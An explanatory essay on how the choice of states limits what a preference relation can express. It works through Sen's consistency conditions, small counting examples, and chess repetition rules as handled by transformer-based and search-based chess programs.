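# How the choice of states limits what preferences can express

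## States, descriptions and preference relations

A preference relation is a ranking that summarises how an agent chooses. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. If the agent never takes y when it could have x, decision theorists say that it prefers x to y and write x ≻ y. The things being ranked are called states, and whoever builds the model decides which facts about the world a state includes. That decision limits the patterns of choice that the ranking can record.

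A chess program moves its rook. Later in the game, the same arrangement of pieces comes up again with the same side to play, and the program moves its bishop. Both moves were legal both times. If states are boards, neither a preference for the rook move nor a preference for the bishop move fits the program's behavior, because each is contradicted by one of its choices.

Yet the program may be deterministic. It may have changed its move because the rules of chess allow a draw when a position keeps recurring, or because it uses a pseudo-random number generator, which computes a random-looking sequence from a stored starting number. An observer who knew the earlier moves or the stored number, neither of which is visible on the board, could have predicted both choices.

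### Three senses of "state"

In models of agents that act step by step, a state is the condition of the environment at a moment, such as the chessboard after move twenty. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an analysis that assumes a sharp boundary between agent and environment, separates these environmental states from the agent's internal states. The agent receives observations across this boundary and sends actions back. The chessboard is an environmental state, while a number stored in the chess program's memory is part of the program's internal state. In this framework, most traditional agents assign utility (a number for how good something is) to environmental states. The stock example is a machine that values the number of paperclips in the world. The framework also allows for agents that value observations, as a game-playing program might value seeing a high score, and for agents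 that value their own actions or internal states.

The statistician Leonard Savage used "state" to mean a state of nature, which is a way the world might be that the agent is uncertain about and cannot control. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella faces two states of nature, rain and no rain. She chooses between acts, each of which assigns a result to every state of nature. Carrying the umbrella gives "dry but burdened" in either weather, while leaving it gives "wet" if it rains and "dry and unburdened" if it doesn't. Preferences in Savage's theory are over these whole assignments. His theorem, as *There are no coherence theorems* summarises it, is that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy a certain set of axioms.

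In a third usage, a state is an outcome, the thing the agent ends up with. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory of expected utility, attached preferences to lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* defines lotteries recursively, so that every outcome is a lottery and so is any probability distribution over finitely many lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, whereas Savage derived them from the agent's preferences. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory treats outcomes as propositions. These theories differ less when nothing is uncertain. Thoma (2021) points out in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that the objects of preference are then the outcomes the agent is certain its choices will bring about.

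An outcome can be as small as a sum of money. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, takes it to be a universe-history, the complete course of events. Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, separates preferences over future states of the world from all other preferences. This distinction affects what a ranking can record. Suppose two people end the year with equal savings, but one kept a promise and the other broke one, and nothing in the final situation reflects the difference. A ranking of final situations has to treat the two years alike, whereas a ranking of histories can place one above the other.

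Some proposals depend on preferences between trajectories, which are courses of events from start to finish. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training artificial agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent could rank two ten-step trajectories but would have no preference between a ten-step trajectory and a twenty-step one. This condition is impossible to state using states that omit how long the process has run.

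### Descriptions as ways of sorting histories

One definition covers both momentary conditions and whole histories. Let a history be the full record of what has happened up to a given moment, or up to the end of the process. A description is a rule that assigns each history to exactly one state. In symbols it is a function f from the set of histories H to a set of states S, and two histories h and h′ count as the same whenever f(h) = f(h′). A state is therefore a class of histories, and everything inside a class is indistinguishable to the model. (Savage's states of nature do a different job, and they keep their full name.)

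Chess gives a simple example. White can advance the king's pawn two squares and then bring out the king's knight, or make the same moves in reverse order. If Black always answers the pawn move by advancing the king's pawn two squares and the knight move by bringing out the queen's knight, both games reach the same position. Describing the games by the board puts both histories in one class, while describing them by the list of moves puts them in two.

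The second description is finer than the first, and the first is coarser than the second. Anyone can reconstruct the board from the moves, so the second description keeps every distinction that the first makes, and it adds some. The finest possible description puts each history in its own class, and the coarsest puts all histories in a single class. Some pairs of descriptions can't be ordered this way. For example, sorting games by the position on the board is neither finer nor coarser than sorting them by the time on the clock, because each description separates histories that the other merges.

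A hidden variable is anything the agent's choice depends on that the description leaves out. In the opening example, the earlier moves and the generator's stored number may both be hidden variables. The states can include the stored number only if the history covers what happens inside the program as well as on the board.

Researchers who model sequential decisions usually want their states to have a further property. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule and a reward, which is a number that scores each step. The transition rule gives P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ when the current state is s and the agent takes action a. The Markov property is the requirement that earlier history adds nothing to this:

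P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ)

The current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state, but they determine the next state itself only when one of those probabilities is 1. In a board game with a single die, a counter on square 10 moves to each of the squares 11 to 16 with probability 1/6, however it got to square 10, so the process has the Markov property even though nobody can predict where the counter will land.

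Whether a process has the Markov property depends on how its state is described as well as on the process itself. If the state of a ball in the air is its height alone, the property fails, because a ball at two metres may be rising or falling, and its height a moment ago helps to predict where it will be next. If the state also includes velocity, the earlier heights add nothing to the prediction, at least for a ball that obeys the simple laws of motion.

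A description can satisfy the Markov property and still omit something the agent responds to, because the equation above constrains how the environment responds to actions, not how the agent chooses them. Suppose a commuter alternates daily between taking the bus and walking, and let the state be "at home in the morning". That state and the action "take the bus" may fix the probability that she arrives on time, whatever happened yesterday, in which case the transition satisfies the Markov property. But her choice depends on how she travelled yesterday, which the state doesn't record.

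### Menus, strict preference, indifference and gaps

A menu is the set of options open to the agent on one occasion. In the simplest setting, each option leads to one state for certain, so a menu is a set of states. In chess, a state can be the position after the program moves but before the opponent replies, so the menu contains one state for each legal move.

Strict preference, x ≻ y, means that the agent does not choose y from any menu that also contains x. This covers menus the agent never faces, so a finite number of observations can refute a strict preference but cannot prove it. The agent need not choose x whenever x is available, since the menu may contain a third state that it prefers to both. According to Thoma, the two least controversial conditions on strict preference are that no state is preferred to itself and that preference is transitive, so that x ≻ y and y ≻ z together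 imply x ≻ z.

Indifference, written x ~ y, means that x and y rank equally. A preference relation is complete if, for every pair of states x and y, it contains x ≻ y, y ≻ x or x ~ y. It is incomplete if it contains none of these for some pair. The two states in that pair are then unranked relative to each other, which is different from being ranked equally.

Observers easily confuse indifference with a missing ranking, because an agent with two options must usually choose one, and a single choice looks the same in both cases. A standard way to tell them apart is to improve one option slightly. Suppose someone regards two job offers as exactly equal, and one employer then raises the salary a little. If her preferences are transitive across ties, she must now prefer the improved offer to the other. If she instead had no ranking of the two jobs, she may prefer the improved offer to its original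 version and still not rank it against the other job.

### Two readings of "preference"

Economists and philosophers disagree about what a preference relation represents. On the behavioural reading, common in economics, saying that an agent prefers x to y just means that it chooses x over y, or would if the choice arose. On the mental reading, which most philosophers of decision theory favour, a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause the choice. Thoma takes the philosopher Daniel Hausman as representative. In 2012 Hausman defended preference as total comparative evaluation, on which an agent prefers x to y just in case it evaluates x as better, taking every relevant consideration into account.

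The behavioural reading has the advantage of being general. People choose by habit, on impulse, from obligation and after long deliberation, and researchers have also applied decision theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons. If preferences only redescribe choices, the same theory applies to all of these cases, as long as the choices are consistent. It also applies to a chess program that selects moves by searching ahead and has no rule in its code that winning a knight is better than winning a pawn.

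Defenders of the mental reading answer that a redescription of choices cannot explain them. We ordinarily explain why someone drinks from a mug by saying that she wants coffee and believes the mug contains it, which gives both the cause of her action and her reason for it. Thoma replies that decision theory describes the objects of preference in much more detail than everyday explanations do. The everyday desire is to drink some coffee, while the preference in a decision-theoretic model might be for drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when one is not running late, with enough left for one's flatmate. Thoma argues that it is often implausible to credit people with separate mental attitudes to such detailed objects, even when they act intentionally and for reasons. If this is right, adding detail to the states is harder to justify on the mental reading than on the behavioural one, because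 each extra distinction is a further claim about somebody's mind.

The behavioural reading still needs some psychology. Suppose the coffee drinker learns that the mug holds tea, and leaves it. The mug and its contents have not changed, so a model that described her options by their physical contents would represent her choices as inconsistent. Thoma therefore holds that even a behavioural theorist must describe the options consistently with the agent's beliefs about them. She regards this as a small concession because it brings in beliefs but not desires.

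*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* takes the more radical position that having preferences is an interpretation observers adopt for some purpose, not a fact about the world. Humans interpret each other this way so readily that having preferences feels like a plain fact.

### The thesis and its four findings

The thesis is that the choice of states determines which regularities in an agent's behaviour a preference relation can record. On the behavioural reading, a preference is only a pattern of choices among the model's states, so if the model merges two histories into one state, no preference can distinguish them. On the mental reading, the agent may well have an attitude that depends on the difference between the two histories, and the thesis concerns only whether the model can represent that attitude.

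Suppose an observer fixes a description, picks two states x and y, and examines what the agent does. There are four possible findings:

1. The agent always chooses x over y.
2. The agent always chooses y over x.
3. No preference between x and y is defined.
4. The observer sees both choices, x over y on one occasion and y over x on another.

The first two findings are ordinary strict preferences. To illustrate the third, suppose a program plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) from a table of replies and always opens in the centre. Its openings give no evidence that it prefers a corner to an edge, or the reverse, because the centre is available whenever either of them is. Suppose also that its table covers only the boards that can arise after a centre opening. If an experimenter sets up some other board, the program makes no move, because the table has no entry for it. The missing entries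 don't affect actual play. A modeller could add a ranking of corner and edge, but nothing the program does would support one ranking over its opposite.

The chess program at the start is a case of the fourth finding. A relation that describes the program as indifferent between the two moves permits both choices. But it would also permit the program to make them in the opposite order, or to play the rook move every time, so it leaves out the regularity that made the program predictable. (A formal test of what a relation can express has to specify how to treat such ties.) If the states include the earlier moves, or the generator's number, the two occasions no longer offer the same pair of states, and each choice can be described as a strict preference. This works whenever some detail of the history determines the choice, but not for an agent whose choices are random and not determined by anything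 beforehand.

Adding detail to the states does not eliminate the third finding and tends to make it more common. If each state includes the full list of moves, two positions from different games are never options in the same choice, so the program never chooses between them. The added detail removes the conflict between the rook move and the bishop move, but it also removes most of the observer's chances to compare states.

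## When a behaviour can be expressed as a preference

A tie between the rook move and the bishop move is consistent with both of the chess program's choices. Whether that is enough depends on how much we require of a preference relation. Under the definition below, the relation must identify all the options that the agent is willing to take, and no others.

### The definition

So far a menu has been a set of states. To compare several descriptions of the same choices, we need menus that stay fixed while the description changes, so let a menu M now be a finite set of histories. Each option is the history that would result if the agent chose it. The two chess occasions offer the same boards, but they are now different menus because their histories include different earlier moves.

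A choice rule C assigns to each menu M a non-empty set C(M), the options the agent is willing to take from M. This set contains a single option if the agent is deterministic, and every option the agent might take if it chooses randomly.

Let f be a description and let ≻ be a relation on its states. Say that x beats y when x ≻ y, and assume that no two states beat each other. The relation expresses the choice rule under f if, for every menu M from which the agent chooses,

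C(M) = { h ∈ M : there is no k ∈ M with f(k) ≻ f(h) }

The agent is willing to take an option exactly when no other available state beats that option's state. A behaviour is expressible under f if at least one relation on the states of f expresses it.

With boards as states, the chess program fails this test. The first time, it rejects the bishop move, so some available board must be preferred to the one the bishop move produces. The second time, it makes the bishop move, so no available board can be preferred to that one. The available boards are the same both times, so no relation can satisfy both requirements. A tie between the two moves also fails, because both would then be in the set on the right, while C(M) contains only one.

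The definition selects options that nothing beats, which are not always the best ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the two rules. An option is best if it is at least as good as every other option on the menu, and undominated if nothing on the menu is better. Someone choosing between two jobs who neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good has two undominated options but no best one. An incomplete relation can therefore express behaviour if the agent chooses undominated options, but may leave the agent with nothing to choose if the option must be best. If A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, a menu of all three has neither a best option nor an undominated one, so both rules fail.

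### Why avoiding worse states is too weak a test

A weaker definition would require only that the agent never choose a dispreferred state. C(M) would have to lie inside the set on the right but could be smaller. The empty relation places no state above any other, so it would meet this requirement whatever the agent does. Every behaviour would then count as expressible under every description, even the one that puts all histories into a single class.

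Requiring completeness does not fix the relaxed definition, because a relation that declares all states equal is complete. Economists know this problem from shopping data. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, note that a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles of goods fits any record of purchases at any prices. The usual remedy is an assumption about the goods, for instance that close to every bundle there is another that the consumer strictly prefers. Purchases can then contradict one another, because no preference of this kind fits someone who buys x when y costs strictly less and buys y when x costs no more than y. We have no such assumption for chessboards, so the test needs some other restriction to rule out any behaviour.

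Freer and Martinelli (2021), in *An Algebraic Approach to Revealed Preference*, warn that a theory that does not assume completeness has no empirical content if a chosen option need only be undominated. The exact definition avoids this problem because it also requires every option that the agent refuses to be beaten by something on the menu. The empty relation therefore expresses only the behaviour of an agent that is willing to take any option.

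The relaxed version can be justified when evidence is limited, because a record of choices shows what someone took but not what else she would have accepted. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018) therefore defines both a weak rationalisation, in which the observed choices must be among the best options, and a strong one, in which they must be exactly the set of best options. The weak version suits an experimenter who sees one choice per menu. Expressibility concerns the choice rule itself, including options the agent would have accepted but did not take, so it requires the exact version, even though an observer may not know the whole rule.

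### Two ways to fail

The right-hand side of the definition depends on a history only through its state, and on a menu only through the set of states it offers. So no preference relation can express the behaviour of an agent that treats differently things that have the same description. The chess program does this across two occasions. An agent can also do it on a single occasion, by taking one of two options that lead to the same state and refusing the other. No state is preferred to itself, so no relation can explain the refusal.

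Suppose the agent does nothing of the kind. Its choices among histories then reduce to choices among states, and one can write c(A) for the states it is willing to take when the available states are A. It can still fail, because its choices from different sets of states may be inconsistent with one another. The economist Amartya Sen identified two conditions that rule this out:

- Contraction: a state that the agent is willing to take from a menu remains acceptable when other states drop off the menu. In symbols, if B ⊆ A, then c(A) ∩ B ⊆ c(B).
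- Expansion: a state that the agent is willing to take from each of two menus remains acceptable when the menus are combined. In symbols, c(A) ∩ c(B) ⊆ c(A ∪ B).

Sen proved in 1971 that a relation can reproduce the choices if and only if both conditions hold. Brandt and Dong (2022) state the theorem in the form used here in *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions*. The "only if" direction is immediate. If nothing in A beats x, then nothing in a smaller menu drawn from A does, and if nothing in A or in B beats x, then nothing in their union does.

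For the other direction, let x ≻ y whenever the agent takes only x from the two-state menu {x, y}. If the agent is willing to take z from A, then by contraction it is also willing to take z from {y, z} for every other y in A, so no state in A is preferred to z. Conversely, if no state in A is preferred to z, then the agent is willing to take z from each of these two-state menus. The union of these menus is A, so by expansion the agent is willing to take z from A.

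In the encyclopedia's example of a contraction failure, a dinner guest called Erna can take the last apple in the basket or nothing, and she politely takes nothing. If there is also an orange, she takes the apple. Removing the orange makes the apple unacceptable, and no relation on {apple, orange, nothing} can represent that.

Expansion can fail while contraction holds. Suppose a university department will hire any applicant who is the best available at teaching or at research. Yusuf is the strongest teacher and the weakest researcher, Zoe is the strongest researcher and the weakest teacher, and Xenia comes second at both. The department would hire Xenia if only Yusuf applied against her, because she is the better researcher, or if only Zoe did, because she is the better teacher. When all three apply, she is best at neither, and the department turns her down. But since neither rival beats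 her in a pair, a preference relation would have to let the department hire her when all three apply.

Some inconsistent choices become consistent when the states are described differently. "Apple" covers both taking the last piece of fruit and taking one of several. If these are separate states, Erna can rank an apple that leaves fruit in the basket above the orange and above taking nothing, and rank taking nothing above the last apple. This ranking reproduces both of her choices. More detail about Xenia's teaching and research would not make the department's choices consistent, because they change with who else has applied.

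Sen's theorem also assumes that every finite non-empty set of options is available as a menu, as *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) points out. With fewer menus, an agent can satisfy both conditions even though no preference expresses its choices. Suppose the only menus are {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {b, c, d}, and the agent chooses a from the first and b from each of the others. Both conditions hold trivially, because no menu contains another and no two combine into a third. But if a preference expressed these choices, a could not beat b, since the agent chooses b from {a, b, d}, and c could not beat b, since the agent chooses b from {b, c, d}. The agent would then also have to accept b from {a, b, c}, where it chooses only a.

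### Refining a description never loses expressible behaviour

A finer description helped in Erna's case. Any behaviour that is expressible under a description f is also expressible under every description finer than f.

To prove this, let g be finer than f. Whenever g puts two histories into one state, f does too, so each state t of g lies inside exactly one state of f. Call that state π(t). Then f(h) = π(g(h)) for every history h. Now suppose that ≻ expresses a choice rule C under f, and define a relation ≻′ on the states of g by carrying the old one over:

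t ≻′ u exactly when π(t) ≻ π(u)

For any two histories k and h on a menu, g(k) ≻′ g(h) exactly when f(k) ≻ f(h), so the same options are undominated under both relations. On every menu M, the undominated options under ≻ are those in C(M), so the same is true under ≻′. This completes the proof.

The carried-over relation does not depend on any distinction that g adds. If f records someone's savings and g records both savings and promises, a ranking by savings under f becomes a ranking by savings alone under g. The finer description can also express new behaviour. If g separates two histories that f merges, and the agent can face a menu of just those two, then taking one and refusing the other can be expressed under g but not under f.

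The proof depends on comparing options and not just states. Suppose the test required only that the states the agent chooses be the undominated ones, and ignored how it selects among options within a state. If the states were savings levels, an agent that always takes high savings over low would pass, even if it chose in a cycle among three high-savings histories, taking the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. If those three histories were then treated as separate states, the same behaviour would no longer count as expressible, because the cycle would be among states.

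### Four histories and two states

A small count shows how much merging can cost. Take four ways a year might go: someone ends it with high or low savings, having kept or broken a promise. Let any selection of these four histories be a menu, and let the records leave out which alternatives were on offer. (With the alternatives included, every choice rule would be expressible.)

If each history is its own state, the four histories can be ranked in 75 ways, allowing ties. One ranking puts all four on the same level, 14 use two levels, 36 use three and 24 use four. If the states record only savings, there are three rankings: high above low, low above high, or the two tied. These correspond to the three of the original 75 in which the promise makes no difference, and the other 72 cannot be expressed.

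One of the lost rankings belongs to a person who cares about the promise first and uses savings only to break ties. The table compares her choices from pairs with the choices that the ranking "high savings above low" permits.

| Menu | She takes | The savings ranking permits |
|---|---|---|
| high/kept, high/broken | high/kept | both |
| low/kept, low/broken | low/kept | both |
| high/kept, low/kept | high/kept | high/kept |
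| high/kept, low/broken | high/kept | high/kept |
| high/broken, low/broken | high/broken | high/broken |
| high/broken, low/kept | low/kept | high/broken |

Reversing the ranking or declaring a tie doesn't help, because either would permit her to break the promise when savings are equal, which she never does.

Any relation without cycles can express a behaviour, even if it is not a ranking with ties. There are 543 relations without cycles on four states, while on two states the only ones are the three rankings with ties. With four states, each menu of two options allows three non-empty choice sets, each menu of three allows seven, and the menu of all four allows 15, which gives 3⁶ × 7⁴ × 15 = 26,254,935 choice rules. Most of these are too inconsistent for any relation on the four histories to express.

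### What refinement leaves unranked

A finer description of the states can turn conflicting choices into a preference, but it cannot supply choices the agent never makes. The noughts-and-crosses program always opens in the centre, and its lookup table covers only the boards that can follow, so it never chooses a move on a board that could only follow a different opening.

Any relation that ranks the centre above the other eight squares expresses the program's opening move. Counting ties, there are 545,835 ways to rank those eight, and all of them are compatible with the program's play.

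An experimenter who sets up a board with the opponent's mark already in the centre learns nothing more, because the program stops without moving. Reading the source code doesn't help either, since it contains only the table and a rule for looking things up in it. There is therefore no fact about which of two positions the program prefers if both could arise only from such a board.

Adding the list of moves, the time or the contents of the program's memory to the state would divide these positions more finely, but the program still wouldn't choose between them. Treating rotated and reflected boards as the same doesn't help either. The centre square stays in the centre under every rotation and reflection, so no board with the opponent's mark there matches one in the table.

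Even a much coarser description does not establish what the program prefers on the boards missing from its table. Suppose the states record only whether the program has two marks in a line, and the program prefers having them on the boards it does know. The modeller could extend that preference to the missing boards, but this would be a guess about a program with a fuller table, because the existing program makes no move there.

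The definition of expressibility covers only menus from which the agent chooses, so an incomplete relation can express the program's behaviour despite these gaps.

### Expressible, accurate, complete and rational

Expressibility is different from accuracy, which is a property of a particular preference relation. A modeller can assign the wrong preferences to an agent whose behaviour is expressible, and can make good predictions about an agent even when its behaviour is inexpressible. For the promise-keeper, the ranking by savings is exactly right on three of the six pairs and excludes her choice on only one. If someone cared about savings first and promises second, her behaviour would also be inexpressible with savings as the states, but the same ranking would be right on four pairs and permit her choice on the other two.

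A preference relation can also express a behaviour without being complete. The person who cannot rank two job offers still cannot rank them after one employer raises the salary slightly. She would take either of the original offers. If the improved offer is added, she would take it or the rival offer, but not the original version. A relation with a single preference, for the improved offer over the original, expresses all of this. A complete ranking with transitive ties cannot, because the original and the improved offer would both have to tie with the rival, and hence with each other.

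If preferences need not be transitive, choices cannot test whether they are complete. Labelling every unranked pair a tie does not change which options are undominated. Freer and Martinelli prove more generally that, without transitivity, any set of choices that a relation can generate within their framework can also be generated by a complete relation. Rewards attached to single states can express less than rankings can, so a behaviour that a relation can express may not be expressible with such rewards.

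Whether a behaviour can be expressed as a preference also does not settle whether the agent is rational. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that one cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Erna is polite, and her choices make sense once one knows the norm she follows. In another example, from the encyclopedia, a visitor would stay for tea rather than go home, but leaves when the host offers tea or cocaine, because he learns something about the host from the new option.

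Not every account of rationality requires contraction. On the account in *Rational choice*, a person is rational if, whenever she would let a series of decisions lead her to an outcome, she would also have chosen that outcome directly from all those the series could lead to. This condition places some limits on choices among ends, but a person can meet it and still violate contraction. Conversely, a single preference relation can exactly express choices that seem irrational, such as always taking the more painful of two otherwise identical treatments for no reason.

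## Behaviour that depends on the past: repetition in chess

The chess program that played two different moves from the same board may have been responding to the rules on repeated positions. Those rules refer to the past, so a player who takes them into account must also consider the past. The rules are precise enough for us to work out how much of the past a description of the game must include.

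### The drawing rules

Under the Laws of Chess that apply from January 2023, a player can claim a draw when the same position has appeared for at least the third time or is about to (International Chess Federation [FIDE], 2022). The appearances need not be close together. Only the player whose turn it is can claim. If her next move would bring about the third appearance, she writes the move down, tells the arbiter that she intends to play it, and claims the draw. If nobody claims, the game continues, but a fifth appearance ends it in a draw automatically.

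Two further rules limit play without progress. A player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves in a row without a capture or pawn move. After 75 such moves by each side, the game automatically ends in a draw, unless the last move gave checkmate.

For repetition, FIDE counts two positions as the same if and only if the same player is to move, the same kinds of pieces stand on the same squares, and the possible moves of all the pieces are the same. The last condition covers two rights that can't be read off the board. One is the right to castle, a joint move of king and rook that a player loses for good once she has moved her king. The other is the right to capture en passant, which lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares as if it had advanced only one, but only on the next move. If a king that could still castle steps forward and back, the board looks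 the same as before, but the position counts as different because the player can no longer castle.

These Laws may soon change. FIDE's *Laws of Chess re-write process* (2025) proposed submitting a new text to the 2026 General Assembly, but in August 2026 the Council sent the draft to a working group (FIDE, 2026). The summary in ChessBase's *Main decisions of the FIDE General Assembly 2026* (2026) mentions no new Laws.

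### What a board, a FEN string and a move list record

Chess software usually stores a position as a FEN string, short for Forsyth–Edwards Notation. This is a single line of text with six fields. The first gives the contents of the board row by row, with capital letters for White's pieces, small letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. The others give the side to move, the remaining castling rights, any square on which an en passant capture might be possible, the number of single moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the number of the current move in the game. The starting position is

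`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`

A move list contains every move from the start of the game.

| | Bare board | FEN string | Move list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the pieces stand | yes | yes | yes |
| Whose turn it is | no | yes | yes |
| Castling and en passant rights | no | yes | yes |
| Moves since the last capture or pawn move | no | yes | yes |
| Which positions have appeared before | no | no | yes |

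The move list is finer than the FEN string, which is finer than the bare board. Even the move list omits some things that matter in a tournament, such as the time left on the clocks, whether a draw offer is open, and which piece a player has touched. The touched piece matters because, under the Laws, a player who touches a piece intending to move it can no longer claim a draw on that move. The rest of this discussion ignores these details.

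### One board, two choices

Suppose White has a king on g1 and a rook, and at move 40 the rook captures Black's last remaining piece apart from the king. A king and rook can force checkmate against a lone king, so White is winning, but she has no clear plan. The game continues like this:

| Move | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | rook captures on a7 | king from g8 to f8 |
| 41 | rook to b7 | king to g8 |
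| 42 | rook to a7 | king to f8 |
| 43 | rook to b7 | king to g8 |
| 44 | king to f2 | |

The board is the same before White's 42nd and 44th moves. At move 42 she puts her rook on a7, repeating the position that followed the capture. If she did this again at move 44, that position would appear for the third time and Black could claim a draw, so she makes a king move that was also available at move 42.

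With boards as states, White's choices conflict as the chess program's did. She chooses "rook on a7" over "king on f2" at move 42 and does the reverse at move 44. At move 44 she could also claim the draw herself by writing down the rook move, but the conflict remains because every board available at move 42 is still available.

The conflict disappears if a state consists of the position after White's move together with the number of times it has now appeared. Her choices then fit a single ranking:

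(rook on a7, second time) ≻ (king on f2, first time) ≻ (rook on a7, third time)

A relation on full move lists also expresses both choices, but as two unconnected facts about one game. The ranking with counts can apply to other games that reach the same positions.

FEN strings are a less obvious case. Before moves 42 and 44 the strings are

`6k1/1R6/8/8/8/8/8/6K1 w - - 3 42`

`6k1/1R6/8/8/8/8/8/6K1 w - - 7 44`

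They differ in the last two numbers. The move number keeps rising, so no FEN string repeats within a game, and an observer has to compare games to see a player contradict herself over FEN strings. In a second game, after the same capture at move 40, Black's king goes to h8, g7, f8 and back to g8, while White's rook goes to a6, b6 and b7. Before move 44 the FEN string is identical to the one above, including the 7 and the 44. But the position with the rook on a7 has appeared only once, so White plays the rook there. Every move open to her leads to the same FEN string as in the first game, yet she chooses differently, which no preference relation on FEN strings can express.

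### A strong program that sees only the present position

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes chess programs built at Google DeepMind that take FEN strings as input. Each program uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, and plays the move with the highest estimate. Most strong chess programs instead search through many possible continuations before they move.

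The group took ten million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish, a leading search-based program, to score the legal moves in each position. They trained networks of up to 270 million parameters on the resulting 15 billion or so scores. The largest network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against human players, which is grandmaster level.

Ruoss and colleagues remark that their input format "technically makes the game non-Markovian", because a FEN string lacks the history needed to apply the repetition rule. In the two rook endings, the FEN string before move 44 is the same, and so is the move "rook to a7", but Black can claim a draw afterwards in only one of them. The current state and action therefore don't determine the probability that the game ends in a draw at the next step. The commuter's choices depended on the past while her environment did not, whereas here the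 game depends on the past and the network's estimates depend only on the current FEN string.

More training of the same kind would not have fixed this, because the group removed duplicate positions and gave each remaining one its own scores. The data therefore could not show that the same position is worth less in one game than in another.

A check added outside the network deals with the problem. Before the program moves, the check finds any move that would trigger the threefold rule and sets its estimated chance of winning to 50%. Suppose the network gives a repeating move 90% and the next best move 80%. The check lowers the first to 50%, so the program plays the second. If the program is losing and its best other moves are at 20% and 10%, a repeating move at 50% ranks highest, so the program plays it to draw.

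The check looks only one move ahead. Suppose both players begin a game by bringing out a knight and moving it back, and then bring the knights out again. If White now retreats the knight a second time, the resulting position has appeared only twice, so the check allows the move. But Black can then retreat the other knight, which brings back the starting position for the third time, and claim a draw. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their programs cannot plan ahead to reduce the risk that an opponent forces a repetition.

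Besides the network that scores moves, the group trained one that scores positions. They used it to build a program that picks the move leading to the position with the worst outlook for the opponent. Apart from ties, the program's choices follow a preference relation on FEN strings by construction. With the repetition check added, the same FEN string can count as nearly won in one game and as a draw in another, so a relation on FEN strings can no longer describe those choices.

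The network that scores moves is different even without the check, because it scores a position and a move together. If two positions differ only in where White's queen stands, and the queen can reach the same two squares from both, the network's design doesn't guarantee that it ranks the two resulting positions the same way from both starting positions. A program can therefore ignore history completely and still lack preferences over the positions its moves produce.

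Missing history caused a second problem. In an overwhelmingly won position, several moves may receive nearly the top score, and the program has no record of which plan its last move belonged to. It may keep switching between winning plans until the position is no longer winning. In a game against a human, one of the smaller networks could force checkmate in three moves but started a line that needed five, because both were in the highest scoring band. The group's remedy was to use Stockfish when the five best moves all score above 99%. If Stockfish also rates those moves as winning, the program plays the one Stockfish ranks first. This makes its play more consistent but doesn't give it any memory of its plan.

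### Programs that receive the history

The other programs in the comparison all receive the moves of the game. Stockfish takes a FEN string and the moves played since. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned by playing itself, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project built on its design, use the full game record. OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct reads the game as text. It was rated 1755 against other programs, while the largest searchless network was rated 2299, so having the full record doesn't ensure strong play.

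In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, Stockfish reached an Elo rating of 2935 and Leela with search reached 2858, while the largest searchless network reached 2299. Access to the game's history can explain only an unknown part of this gap, because the programs also differ in their training and in whether they search. For these reasons, Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading too much into such comparisons.

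A program can also give its network part of the history and leave the rest to its search. AlphaZero's network takes the eight most recent positions, each marked if it has appeared before. Leela's networks follow the same design, including ChessFormer, a transformer that the project published in 2024. Eight positions go back only four moves for each player, so the search has to use the game record to detect moves that would repeat an older position.

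Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so search programs store their result for a position in a table and look it up when they reach the position again. The table turns the tree of possible games into a graph in which different histories share a node. This saves a lot of work, but a stored result may be correct only for the sequence of moves that the program was examining at the time. Computer scientists call this the graph-history interaction problem.

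Suppose White's only winning move from position S leads to position R. The program first reaches S in a line where R has already appeared twice. The winning move would now let Black claim a draw, so the program stores "draw" for S. When it later reaches S by a route on which R has never appeared, it looks up "draw" and may reject a winning line. If it had analysed the lines in the opposite order, it could have stored "win" and relied on that result in the line where the game is drawn.

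Labelling each stored result with the whole history would prevent these errors, but the program would almost never reuse an entry, so the table would save little work. Programs can instead avoid storing results that depended on a repetition, recheck a stored result before relying on it in a new line, or label results with only the part of the history that can still matter.

### How much history is enough

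To identify that part, let T(h) be the way the rules treat a history h: which moves are legal, which draws the player can claim, and whether the game has ended and with what result. Write hm for the history h followed by the move m. A description f is sufficient for the rules if two conditions hold whenever f(h) = f(h′):

1. T(h) = T(h′), so the rules treat the two histories alike now.
2. f(hm) = f(h′m) for every legal move m, so the two histories still share a state after the same move.

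The second condition lets us update the state from the latest move without going back to the full record. A state made up of the position and its number of appearances fails this condition, although it was enough to express White's choices in the rook ending. If we know only that the current position has appeared twice, we cannot tell how often the position after the next move has appeared.

The coarsest sufficient description merges two histories exactly when every continuation gets the same treatment after either one. In symbols, h ≈ h′ when T(hw) = T(h′w) for every sequence w of further legal moves, including the empty sequence.

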